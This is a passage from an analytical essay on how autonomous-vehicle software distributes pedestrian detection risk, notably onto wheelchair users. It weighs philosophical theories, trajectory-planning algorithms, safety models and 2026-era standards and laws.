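Replacing human drivers with the old software halves both miss rates. B's rate falls by 20 percentage points and everyone else's by one, but B's is still 20 times as high. Going straight from human drivers to the new software also helps everyone, cutting the rate by 75% for most people and by 37.5% for B. Only the step from the old software to the new makes anyone worse off. The company can truthfully tell members of B that they are safer than they were with human drivers, but they can correctly reply that they were safer still with the old software.

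### Minimizing total harm

If every injury matters equally, whoever suffers it, and every miss is equally likely to cause one, the company should release the update, because the new software misses 39 fewer people. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue from a concern for reducing harm that, under plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car instead of riding in an automated one would become as wrong as driving drunk. Governments could then justifiably ban the sale of new ordinary cars, for much the same reasons that they can require vaccination.

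Positive risk balance is a less demanding standard that allows a company to use an automated system if it causes less total harm than the human activity it replaces. Both versions of the software pass easily, so the standard doesn't help a company decide on the update. Whether a system passes also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of ordinary traffic, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. The computer drives worse than a person would in the same car, but the automated cars still pass.

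The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to judging risks by their total alone. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. Sending in the only available repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying, while releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman is sent and 10 if the gas is released, so anyone who minimizes expected deaths must send him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair and would infringe his rights.

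Defenders of minimizing total expected harm can reply that, over many decisions, this approach makes nearly everyone safer. Hansson himself sees a case for it in regulating car safety equipment. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, adds that people rarely know in advance which dangerous situations they will be in, so cars that minimize total harm tend to spread risk evenly. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who regularly travels a road in only one direction, but considers them unusual.

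That reply works when chance determines who is in the way, but not if group B's members use wheelchairs, because they have the same outline in every encounter and every car with the same software recognizes it equally poorly. Still, the update is much milder than the repairman's case. Someone who would never send him to a likely death could accept raising a miss rate from 20% to 25% to help many others.

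### Goodall's case for risk management

Discussions of automated cars often start from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, thinks this focuses too much on rare dilemmas whose outcomes are certain. Cars also distribute risk through their position in a lane and the room they leave a pedestrian. He recommends that, for each available action, developers multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results, then compare the totals.

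Goodall's example comes from a Google patent. A car is stopped behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and its software must decide whether to change lanes to see better. The patent rates the harm of hitting a pedestrian at 100,000 and the probability at 0.001%, then multiplies them to get a penalty of 1. A 10% chance of losing a useful camera view, with a harm of 10, has the same penalty. These numbers are only illustrations, but Goodall values that investigators could inspect such figures after a crash and change them. A strict ranking that puts avoiding another car above everything except people might make a car speed up for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision, instead of braking and having a minor one.

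Goodall recognizes that the method can move risk onto people who never agreed to it. If a car travels between a truck and a small car, staying closer to the small car may minimize expected harm, but over millions of miles the drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes. He suggests openness about how the software divides risk, and giving a life more weight as death becomes more likely. He was thinking of nearly certain deaths, but the same idea can change the verdict on the update. If $p_i$ is the chance that the software misses person $i$, a weighted total is:

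$$H_k = \sum_i p_i^{\,k}$$

With $k=1$, this is the expected number of people missed, and the new software does better, with 99 against 138 for the old. With $k=2$, which gives extra weight to high individual risks, the old software does better, with 8.98 against 12.75 for the new. The ranking reverses at about $k=1.5$. The arithmetic is transparent, as Goodall wants, but a developer can't use it to determine which $k$ is fair.

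### Koopman's limit on risk transfer

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, and Widen consider a positive risk balance, meaning less total harm than human drivers cause, necessary but not sufficient. In one of their examples, automated cars halve total deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman and Widen want companies to minimize or eliminate risk transfer, especially to vulnerable people. Their examples include children, people with mobility restrictions, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing.

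In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman explains why a separate limit is better than a weighted total. With a weighted total, a company could offset additional pedestrian deaths by preventing enough passenger deaths, even if each pedestrian death counted double. He instead proposes several minimum requirements, including no substantive increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. A car that failed any of them would be unacceptable, however well it did on the others. In an earlier presentation, Koopman (2024) also called for extra effort to reduce the risk to vulnerable groups, which could reduce disadvantages that human drivers created.

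Such a limit can leave more people at risk than it protects. Rejecting the update spares ten members of B but leaves 49 other people undetected. Almost any new technology also changes who gets hurt. According to a post on the blog of ANSI, the American standards institute, driverless cars will both shrink the set of people harmed and "move the set". If people are divided into groups in enough ways, some group will always end up worse off.

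Koopman's wording partly answers this. His limit applies only to substantive increases in risk for identifiable groups, so it would cover wheelchair users but not people who happened to be on a certain street. He also accepts that meeting every requirement may save somewhat fewer lives at first. The baseline remains unclear. The update breaks the limit if it is compared with the old software, but not if it is compared with human drivers.

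Much of his argument concerns what the public will accept. He is probably right that people would be outraged by cars that killed only schoolchildren. But the public might tolerate extra risk to a group it seldom thinks about, and its tolerance would not make that risk fair.

### Contractualism, before and after the harm

Contractualists try to explain what each person is owed. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare one person's objection with another's, and don't add up small benefits to many people to outweigh a serious burden on one.

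If contractualists judge objections to a risky activity after the harm has happened (*ex post*), a pedestrian killed by a car seems to have a stronger objection to driving than anyone has to giving up the convenience. That would rule out driving altogether. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends judging objections beforehand (*ex ante*), by how much a policy is expected to help or hurt each person. Driving can then be acceptable if everyone can expect to gain from it, even though it will kill somebody.

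The *ex ante* view is often the more permissive one, but it is stricter about the update. The new software raises each B member's chance of being missed by 5 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by only 0.5. Each member of B therefore has an objection ten times as strong as anyone else's, and the size of the other group doesn't matter, so the company should keep the old version. On the *ex post* view, the complaints are equally serious because someone goes undetected under either version. Many contractualists let the number of people affected break such a tie, which would favor the new software.

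But the *ex ante* verdict depends on whether anyone has tested the software on B separately. If nobody has, the company knows only that the average pedestrian's chance of being missed falls from 1.38% to 0.99%. By that estimate everyone gains and no one can object. Measuring the gap would make a permissible update impermissible, so a company might prefer not to measure it. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, raises the broader problem that *ex ante* views give moral weight to irrelevant information about people's identities.

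*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a solution by weighing complaints according to objective risk, not the risk that the available evidence suggests. The software's miss rate for B is 25% whether or not anyone has measured it, so ignorance would no longer excuse the company. But objective risk may differ within a group. Of the 200 people in B, the software could always miss 50 and always find the other 150. If every miss were predetermined in this way, the update would remove all protection from some people and give full protection to others. Their complaints would be equally strong, so the verdict would again be a tie.

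Contractualists still disagree about which view is better. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the *ex ante* view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends an *ex post* one. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the *ex post* view against the charge that it forbids useful activities. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. This proposal is attractive for the update because it would break the *ex post* tie on grounds other than numbers. Somebody gets hurt with or without the update, but only members of B have to cross the street knowing that one car in four may not detect them.

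### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what could override it. He arrives at his answer by correcting a series of rules:

1. A greater benefit to anyone justifies a risk. This would let a company endanger one person for another's profit.
2. Only a greater benefit to the person at risk justifies it. This would stop all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass.
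3. A shared practice justifies it if several people face the same risk and the practice benefits the person at risk. You may drive near me if I may drive near you. But this doesn't cover exchanges of different risks, such as living near a factory whose products other people use while they live near one that supplies me.
4. A social system of risk-taking justifies it if the system works to that person's advantage. This would still allow a system that gives one class great benefits and leaves another, exposed to most of the danger, barely better off than it would be outside society.
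5. The system must also be equitable, so that the person gets a fair share of its advantages.

His final rule requires the company to justify exposing a particular person to the risk, as well as the risk itself. It would have to explain to a wheelchair user why her chance of being missed rose from 20% to 25%. The company could answer that different updates help different people and that she will gain from the series as a whole. That could be a good answer if some updates were chosen to help people like her. But B makes up only 2% of the people counted in the overall miss rate, so if the company picks every update by that rate, a long run of updates could leave the group behind.

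The word "equitable" is hard to apply here. Compared with human drivers, the new software lowers B's miss rate by 15 percentage points and everyone else's by 1.5. B therefore gains much more in percentage points but less in proportion to its miss rate with human drivers. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs to be specified further, but it does exclude the defense that other people's gains are enough.

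### Leben and the worst-off person

The philosopher Derek Leben offers a more exact rule based on John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would have. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) sets it out for crashes in which someone will be harmed whatever the car does. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action. It then takes the action whose lowest individual chance is highest, a procedure called maximin:

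$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_i \; p_i(a)$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is person $i$'s chance of surviving action $a$. Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, defends the same principle for other autonomous machines.

Leben's maximin rule would do little to help group B if a car's software applied it, because the rule needs an estimate for every person and the software has none for someone it hasn't detected. Goodall's risk calculations have the same problem. Leben's rule is more useful for choosing between versions of the software. The old version finds a member of B 80% of the time and the new one 75%, so under maximin the old version is the better choice.

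*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) argues against Leben's answer for crashes. For software, the most obvious problem is that maximin gives so little weight to other people's interests. If an update detected all 98 people outside B whom the old version misses, but raised B's miss rate from 20% to 20.1%, maximin would rule it out to avoid one-fifth of an additional miss.

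It is also doubtful that people in Rawls's position would choose maximin. Someone with a 2% chance of belonging to B could compare the overall rates, 1.38% and 0.99%, and choose the new software. Hansson points out that the debate after Rawls produced no single rule for risk that everyone in such a position would accept. A defender of maximin can answer that people don't get a new group each day, so someone who uses a wheelchair for life can't count on later luck to make up for the added risk. That is a strong reason to give B's losses more weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring all other losses.

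### Liu's charge of structural discrimination

Law scholar Hin-Yan Liu argues in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that asking whether each decision is justified can hide the harm that many such decisions do together. Liu uses an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists. The car would minimize harm by hitting the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. One driver could defend that choice, but thousands of cars following the same rule would make helmet wearers a preferred target.

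Liu identifies three ways in which automated vehicles could discriminate: manufacturers may favor passengers, who are their customers, over people outside; vehicles with identical or similar software may repeat a single choice until it becomes a pattern; and cities may rebuild streets in ways that exclude pedestrians. The second fits group B best. Developers can have good reasons to filter out small figures, weight every example equally and use one confidence threshold, but the resulting systems can still miss the same people in every city. Liu expects such cases to be difficult to address under discrimination law because nobody intended the result.

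The studies of drivers in Portland suggest that human drivers also treat groups differently. No one can correct all human drivers overnight, while a company can correct a fleet with one update. Liu agrees that a bias in hand-written code may be easier to fix because it has a central source. But a company will fix a pattern only if it has looked for it and has some reason to change it, and the people who bear the risk are usually not its customers.

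He considers giving cars more varied software, or adding chance to their decisions, but doubts that randomness would solve the underlying problem. It would not help B much. If different cars used different detectors that each missed 25% of the group, Adam, who pushes his wheelchair backward, would no longer be invisible to every car, but the average risk to the group would stay the same.

### Slowing down and the leveling-down objection

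As a third choice, the company could install the new software and slow all its cars enough that they detect members of B as reliably as everyone else. Suppose the extra time reduces B's miss rate to 0.5% and leaves the rate for everyone else unchanged. The cars would then miss one member of B and 49 other people.

Equality alone is not a good reason to choose this. The company could also close the gap by making the detector miss 25% of people in every group. The leveling-down objection is that anyone who values equality for its own sake must consider that outcome better in one respect, although it is better for nobody. Berkey avoids the objection by giving priority to reducing total harm and seeking an equal distribution only as far as that priority allows.

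Slowing down also mostly avoids leveling down, since it makes members of B safer. But passengers lose time, including those who belong to B. If the company kept reducing speed after B had stopped benefiting, just to make two statistics match, the extra delay would be pure leveling down. Waiting to replace human drivers until the software detected both groups equally well would be worse still, because human drivers miss more people in both groups than either version of the software does.

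Slowing a car from 40 km/h to 30 km/h lengthens a 5 km trip from 7.5 minutes to 10. Goodall cites US government values from 2015 of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of travel time. By those values, delaying one passenger by 2.5 minutes per trip is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one death in about 17 million trips, or 53 million miles. Waymo's fleet has had fewer than two pedestrian injury crashes of any severity per 53 million miles. Slowing every trip this much would therefore probably fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, though it would pass one that counted only injuries.

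A contractualist would not add up the lost minutes of 17 million passengers, but the result depends on whether objections are judged after the outcome is known (*ex post*) or before (*ex ante*). *Ex post*, no passenger's delay compares with a death, so the cars should slow down. *Ex ante*, someone who rides twice each working day loses about 21 hours a year, worth $277 by the government's figure. The earlier estimate of wheelchair users' death rate in road crashes was 2.07 per 100,000 a year, and removing that entire risk would be worth about $195 a year to each of them. This comparison leaves out injuries, which are far more common, but it shows that the *ex ante* view, which protected B from the update, could favor the commuter here.

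Slower cars might also lose customers. If more than about 22% of trips went back to human drivers, the total number of people missed would rise above 99, the number missed by the new software at normal speed. Members of B would still be better off, so slowing down would then transfer risk to everyone else. A reader who commented on Koopman's post argued similarly that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways would reduce crashes, but that society would not accept it and shouldn't.

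These drawbacks are a much stronger argument against slowing down everywhere than against slowing down near schools, clinics and busy crossings. Berkey also gives a reason for passengers to bear more of the burden. Pedestrians expose others to almost no risk by using the street, while people who ride in cars do so for their own benefit. *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020) similarly concludes that cars should shift risk from bystanders to users, other things being equal. But its argument applies to users who have reasonable alternatives, and a disabled passenger who can't drive or reach a bus may have none.

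### Who should adapt?

Another way to reduce misses is to ask pedestrians to behave more predictably. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.AI, did so in 2018, a few months after the Uber crash in Tempe. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), his message to the public was "Please be lawful and please be considerate."

Ng argued that people have always adapted to new forms of transportation. They learned not to stand on railroad tracks, and to drive carefully around school buses because children may run out. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks quotes an interview in which Ng said that many teams could handle someone on a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous, which is hard to dispute. One of Brooks's readers defended Ng by noting that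 no car can avoid a person who jumps out from behind a parked bus.

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, answered that the great promise of self-driving cars had been to eliminate traffic deaths without retraining everybody else. If governments could change behavior just by asking, he said, they could save thousands of lives immediately by asking people to stop driving drunk. The psychologist Gary Marcus told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was redefining the goal to make it easier, and that if cars need to be kept apart from people, trains already exist. Streetsblog USA responded with an article titled *If Self-Driving Cars Can't Detect Jaywalkers, They Shouldn't Be on the Roads* (2018). Uber and Waymo said they were aiming for cars that could handle the world as it is.

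Ng's examples also weaken his argument. Trains run on separate tracks that people can see and avoid, while cars share streets with everyone. Around school buses, drivers adapt to the children. Pedestrians also have not always changed their behavior freely in response to danger. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because carmakers lobbied for it in the 1920s, largely to prevent strict speed limits. Liu fears that automated cars could lead to similar laws that keep people off some streets altogether.

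Education may still help. One company founder interviewed for the same article credited campaigns in the 1960s with helping to reduce German pedestrian deaths from over 6,000 in 1970 to under 500 in 2016. But roads, cars and medical care also improved greatly over those decades, so the drop is little evidence of the campaigns' effect. Pedestrians and cars can also each adapt to the other. *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* describes a pedestrian who wants to cross just behind a passing car and loses time when the driver brakes to let him go first. A car that behaves predictably makes crossing easier for people who can see and judge its movement.

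The appeal is fairest when it concerns people who choose to behave strangely. Waymo has met pedestrians who repeatedly step in front of its cars as a prank. They have little ground for complaint if a car stops abruptly or makes them wait, but it should still try not to hit them. The case of Elaine Herzberg, whom the Uber car killed, is less clear. She chose to cross away from a crosswalk, but people did this often enough that Uber could have planned for it.

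A young child can't reliably judge traffic. Adam can't make his legs push the chair forward, so asking him to move predictably amounts to asking him not to cross. He may also be acting lawfully already, since nothing requires a person at a crosswalk to face the way he is going. Someone whose wheelchair is in the road because snow covers the sidewalk may be acting lawfully too. Telling these people to be lawful and considerate would shift the blame for a crash without preventing it.

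Software usually can't distinguish people who choose their behavior from people who can't help it. If a car brakes only for the second group, it will sometimes mistake a disabled person for a prankster. The safer policy is to avoid hitting anyone and settle fault later. Koopman would judge an automated car by whether it could reasonably have avoided the crash, not by who was to blame.

### Consent, benefit and compensation

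Pedestrians never agreed to share streets with automated cars, but requiring each person's actual consent would give everyone a veto and bring society to a standstill. Hansson notes that one resident could then stop all driving in town, and another could stop that resident from heating her house with coal. So a lack of consent can't be enough to rule out a risk, though it does put more of a burden on the people who impose the risk.

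Goodall adopts a list of questions from Hansson that make this burden more specific, including whether the people at risk benefit, whether they have a say, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker profits from their exposure. Group B does badly on most of these. If automated taxis can't carry Adam's wheelchair, he encounters them on the street but can't ride in them. He may still benefit if they replace worse human drivers, but he can't know whether he does because carmakers don't publish miss rates for people like him. The company that chooses the software earns money from other people's trips. Children can neither consent nor assess the information, so someone else has to speak for them.

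A company could improve some of this without solving the detection problem. It could publish its miss rates, let disabled people help decide which errors to fix first, and make its vehicles accessible. Accessible taxis would give wheelchair users a larger share of the benefit, but would not protect those who never ride in one.

Compensation can also make a risk fairer, and most people would expect a company to pay someone its car had injured. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, *ex ante* contractualism has trouble explaining why the company should pay. If the risk was justifiable to the victim beforehand, the view seems to offer no basis for owing compensation after the injury. An *ex post* view can base the duty to pay on the injury itself. Hansson's approach can perhaps explain the duty too, because a system that left its victims to pay their own medical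 bills would hardly be equitable.

Compensation also requires a responsible party with money to pay. In *Highly Automated Vehicles & Discrimination Against Low-Income Persons*, Widen criticizes laws that permit testing on public roads without requiring a reasonable level of insurance. Even with good insurance, a company might find it cheaper to pay occasional claims from a small group than to fix the software, and money can't compensate the person who has died. People who change their lives to avoid the danger also go uncompensated. A wheelchair user who stops crossing a street because she doesn't trust the cars there has lost something, but she has no injury to claim for.

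## How planning software, safety standards and laws allocate the risk

Engineers have written some of these moral principles into software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that weighs the risk to every road user the car has detected when it chooses the car's path and speed. Its developers have tested it only in simulation, but the code is public, so anyone can check how it divides risk.

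### How the planner chooses a path

At each time step, the planner goes through four stages:

1. It generates many possible trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, and estimates the risk that each would pose to each road user.
2. It sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others remain.
3. It gives each remaining trajectory a cost that combines risk, comfort and progress toward the destination.
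4. It follows the trajectory with the lowest cost, then starts again.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. The probability comes from a neural network that forecasts where each road user will go and how uncertain the forecast is. The harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much a collision would change a person's speed. When road users A and B collide, the change for A depends on their masses, $m_A$ and $m_B$, and on $u$, their speed relative to each other, which the planner works out from both speeds and the angle of the collision:

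$$\Delta v_A = \frac{u}{1 + m_A/m_B}$$

If an 1,800 kg car traveling at 36 km/h hits a standing 75 kg person, the person's speed changes by about 35 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. Separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, fitted to US crash records, convert each speed change into a probability of serious injury.

The harm estimate deliberately ignores personal characteristics such as age and sex. This keeps the car from valuing some lives above others, but the planner then does not account for an older person's greater chance of serious injury in the same crash.

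The cap on risk applies to single maneuvers. A car might have to stay behind cyclists, for example, because overtaking them would exceed the cap. If every option exceeds the cap, the planner selects a maneuver based only on risk, not comfort or progress. The cap therefore prevents needless risks but can't guarantee anyone a safe level. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the cap, because they think road users should agree on one.

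The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- **Total risk**, $J_B$, is the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality**, $J_E$, is the average difference in risk between each pair of them.
- **The worst-off person**, $J_M$, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable the collision. Leben's rule, by contrast, compares people's chances of survival.
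- **Responsibility**, $J_R$, is a discount on the risk to people who created the danger.

The weights $w$ determine how much each principle counts. The published formula contains two slips: it prints $J_B$ instead of $J_R$, and it doesn't average the discount over road users. If the formula is taken literally, the second slip could make the planner prefer to endanger someone it held responsible, which the paper rules out. The example below corrects both.

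Suppose a car can pass a pedestrian on either of two paths. Path 2 leaves the pedestrian more room but takes the car closer to a concrete barrier. The greatest possible harm is the same on both, so $J_M$ does not affect the choice between them. All the numbers are invented.

| | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Average risk | 0.0025 | 0.0030 |
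| Difference in risk | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| Cost with equal weights | 0.0055 | 0.0050 |
| Cost if the pedestrian is 60% responsible | 0.0043 | 0.0044 |

Software that minimizes only total risk selects path 1. If it gives equality the same weight as total risk, it selects path 2, which halves the pedestrian's risk. But if it also assigns the pedestrian 60% of the responsibility for the danger, it selects path 1 again.

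The planner assigns responsibility partly by calculating where each person could physically and legally go. Someone outside that area counts as responsible, so a wheelchair user forced into the road by snow could lose some protection. The planner always assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility because they create most of the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues recognize that a careless pedestrian differs from one fleeing an attacker, but accept that software will have limited information about such circumstances.

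### Who gained in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility discount. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimizes only the automated car's own risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each type of road user. The automated car's risks were similar under both planners, but everyone else's were lower under the ethical planner, especially those of pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than the car did, because a crash would hurt them more.

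The simulated crashes fit this pattern less well. Total harm to vulnerable road users was about the same under the two planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but the result is little evidence that the planner would reduce injuries among the people it is meant to protect. The comparison also puts all vulnerable road users in one group, so it can't show whether a child or a wheelchair user benefited as much as other pedestrians.

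*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) objects that such planners estimate risk only from the automated car's point of view. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software tracks both vehicles and may rate the maneuver as safe. The other driver doesn't know the car is there and may react badly when it cuts in. The earlier planner does ignore how well other people can predict the car, but the paper goes too far in saying that it ignores all such differences between road users. The planner's harm formula assigns a greater change in speed to the lighter party.

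Their own planner can minimize the risk as the automated car estimates it, the risk as other road users would estimate it, or the average of the two, which they call collective risk. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, merges and on a highway. Compared with minimizing only the car's own estimate, minimizing collective risk lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the risk to the automated car by 7.5% to 8.7%. Minimizing only the other road users' estimates gave the worst overall result because it put the automated car in much more danger.

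Both studies suggest that a car can protect others while only slightly increasing the risk to its own passengers. Tolksdorf and colleagues give more precise percentages, but their examples involve other vehicles, so the percentages can't be applied to pedestrians. The percentages also depend on how uncertain other drivers are about the car's next move, which the team set by hand.

When the software assumed that others could hardly predict the car's movements, the car drove more cautiously, for instance by merging into a later and larger gap. The same approach could protect a blind pedestrian who doesn't know a car is coming. But the car would first have to recognize that the person is blind, and the model tested in X-World almost never detected canes.

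### People missing from the calculation

These planners can weigh risk only to people the perception system has detected. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the example, the software counts only the passenger's risk, 0.001 on path 1 and 0.004 on path 2, and takes path 1. The pedestrian's risk is then twice what it would have been on path 2, and the car's failure to brake raises it further. Giving more weight to equality or to the worst-off person would not help, because neither calculation includes the pedestrian.

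A wrong forecast can have nearly the same effect. If Adam rolls his wheelchair backward into the road and the software predicts that he will move the way he faces, its forecast can be off by 3 meters after one second, as calculated earlier. If the software models its errors as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, it assigns a probability of about one in a billion to an error that large in his direction, so his calculated risk is practically zero however high the estimated harm.

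The principle about the worst-off person offers Adam some protection because it ignores probability. As long as the planner treats a collision with him as possible, the principle favors slowing down near him. But it equally favors slowing down near everyone else beside the road, so a weight high enough to protect Adam could make the car very slow.

Geisslinger and colleagues modeled uncertainty in forecasts but not errors in detection. A planner could allow for people the detector may have missed by adding a risk based on its known miss rate in similar places. But that rate would reflect mostly typical pedestrians, and the rates for people like Adam are unknown.

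### How others may be expected to move

A car that prepared for every possible movement could hardly drive past anyone, so developers limit the movements it has to expect. IEEE 2846, a voluntary standard from 2022, lists the minimum assumptions an automated vehicle should make about other road users, as limits on quantities such as speed, acceleration and change of direction. Developers choose the values of these limits, and movements within them count as reasonably foreseeable. According to *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023), that means technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A developer could film a city for a week without seeing anyone move as Adam does, and might conclude that the rate for such movement is zero.

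An earlier model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, uses such limits to define a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted to prove that an automated car would never cause a crash, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. In the model, the farthest that a road user can travel before stopping is:

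$$d = v\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

Here $v$ is the person's speed, $\rho$ their response time, $a$ their greatest acceleration and $b$ their braking rate. For a pedestrian standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a response time of half a second and set $a$ and $b$ to 2 m/s², which gives 50 centimeters. The car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, they state a distance of about 15 meters, but their parameters give only about 5.

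Half a meter is enough only if the pedestrian stops after half a second. A blind person who hasn't noticed the car, or a small child, may keep going. The distance also depends heavily on the assumed acceleration. Certad and colleagues derived limits from nearly three hours of drone video of a German university campus, taking the highest value recorded for each quantity. The greatest acceleration among 1,464 pedestrian crossings was 6.45 m/s², which would increase the distance from half a meter to 3.4 meters.

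That acceleration is more than twice the 3.09 m/s² that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt, so it may well be a tracking error. The published limit on how fast a crossing pedestrian turns, 4.4 degrees per second, is too low, because turning around at that rate would take 41 seconds. Better measurements could correct both numbers, but limits taken from recordings will still depend on who passed the camera, and a university campus on a weekday probably has few children.

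A wrong direction can be as dangerous as a wrong speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes that a moving pedestrian changes direction only within a set limit and then travels in a straight line. Suppose Adam is rolling backward at 1.5 m/s toward the path of a car and is 2 meters from that path. The car is traveling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s). If the software infers his direction from the way he faces, all the positions it predicts for him lie toward the sidewalk, and the car may keep its speed.

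The car is 20 meters away, responds in half a second and brakes at 4.6 m/s², the rate used in earlier examples. If it knows Adam's real direction from the start, it stops within:

$$11.1 \times 0.5 + \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 4.6} \approx 19 \text{ meters}$$

If it needs one more second to discard the wrong direction, it travels 16.7 meters before braking and has only 3.3 meters left. It then hits him at:

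$$\sqrt{11.1^2 - 2 \times 4.6 \times 3.3} \approx 9.6 \text{ m/s}$$

That is about 35 km/h. By then, Adam is 0.7 meters inside the car's path. The model's arithmetic is correct, but the proof that the car behaves safely holds only if its assumptions about Adam are true. Software that inferred Adam's direction from his earlier positions could avoid the crash.

People whose movements fall outside the limits bear the risk, and sometimes the blame as well. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, and the car may drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If that person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. Adam would have a better claim on a residential street, where the model gives pedestrians priority, but a company could still argue that nobody could reasonably have expected him to roll backward.

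The model also lets a car drive as if a child hidden behind a parked car won't jump into the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that preparing for the worst at every blind spot would make normal driving impossible. But they want regulators to help set the limits, and they allow the limits to vary by place. A regulator could therefore require cars outside a school to allow for children running out, the kind of caution at issue in the Santa Monica collision.

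### What standards and laws require for groups

Standards and laws can require developers to look for people the usual assumptions don't fit, or let them rely on good average performance. The table compares the main standards and laws as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Binding? | Test or number? | Can an average satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, a US safety standard | Only if a law or contract adopts it | Safety case; no required score | Depends on the safety case |
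| ISO 21448, an international safety standard | Only if a law or contract adopts it | Developer sets the criteria | Yes, if the developer chooses one |
| German ethics code (2017) | No | Less harm than human driving; no number | Mostly |
| EU expert group (2020) | No | No number | Not an average over all road users |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes | Careful and competent driving; no number | For its aim of better overall safety |
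| UK draft safety principles (2026) | Not yet | Expected behaviors; no number | No, as now worded |
| UN rules for automated driving (2026) | Not yet | Audits, tests and a safety case | Probably |
| US braking standard, FMVSS 127 | Yes, but compliance starts in 2029 | Pass-or-fail track tests | No, but only two dummies count |
| US law on vehicle defects | Yes | No number | No |

UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists many hazards for developers to consider, but sets no limit on how often a vehicle may fail to detect a person. ISO 21448 covers dangers caused by an inadequate design rather than a broken part, such as a detector's failure to recognize a person in a wheelchair. Developers have to look for such weaknesses and show that the remaining risk meets criteria they have set themselves, which can be averages such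 as crashes per hour of driving.

The German code, written by a government-appointed commission, accepts automated driving only if it has a positive risk balance, meaning that it causes less harm than human driving. The code also forbids software to choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when a crash is unavoidable, and a 2021 German law includes a similar ban. These bans cover deliberate choices, so they don't apply when a car hits a wheelchair user because its software never detected her.

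The European Commission's expert group went further, asking that no category of road user face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. As Geisslinger and colleagues note, it also wanted vulnerable road users to have similar protection to everyone else. Fewer deaths among passengers therefore couldn't make up for more deaths among pedestrians. But pedestrians are a broad category, and their average risk can fall even if the risk rises for the few who use wheelchairs.

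### Britain's draft safety principles

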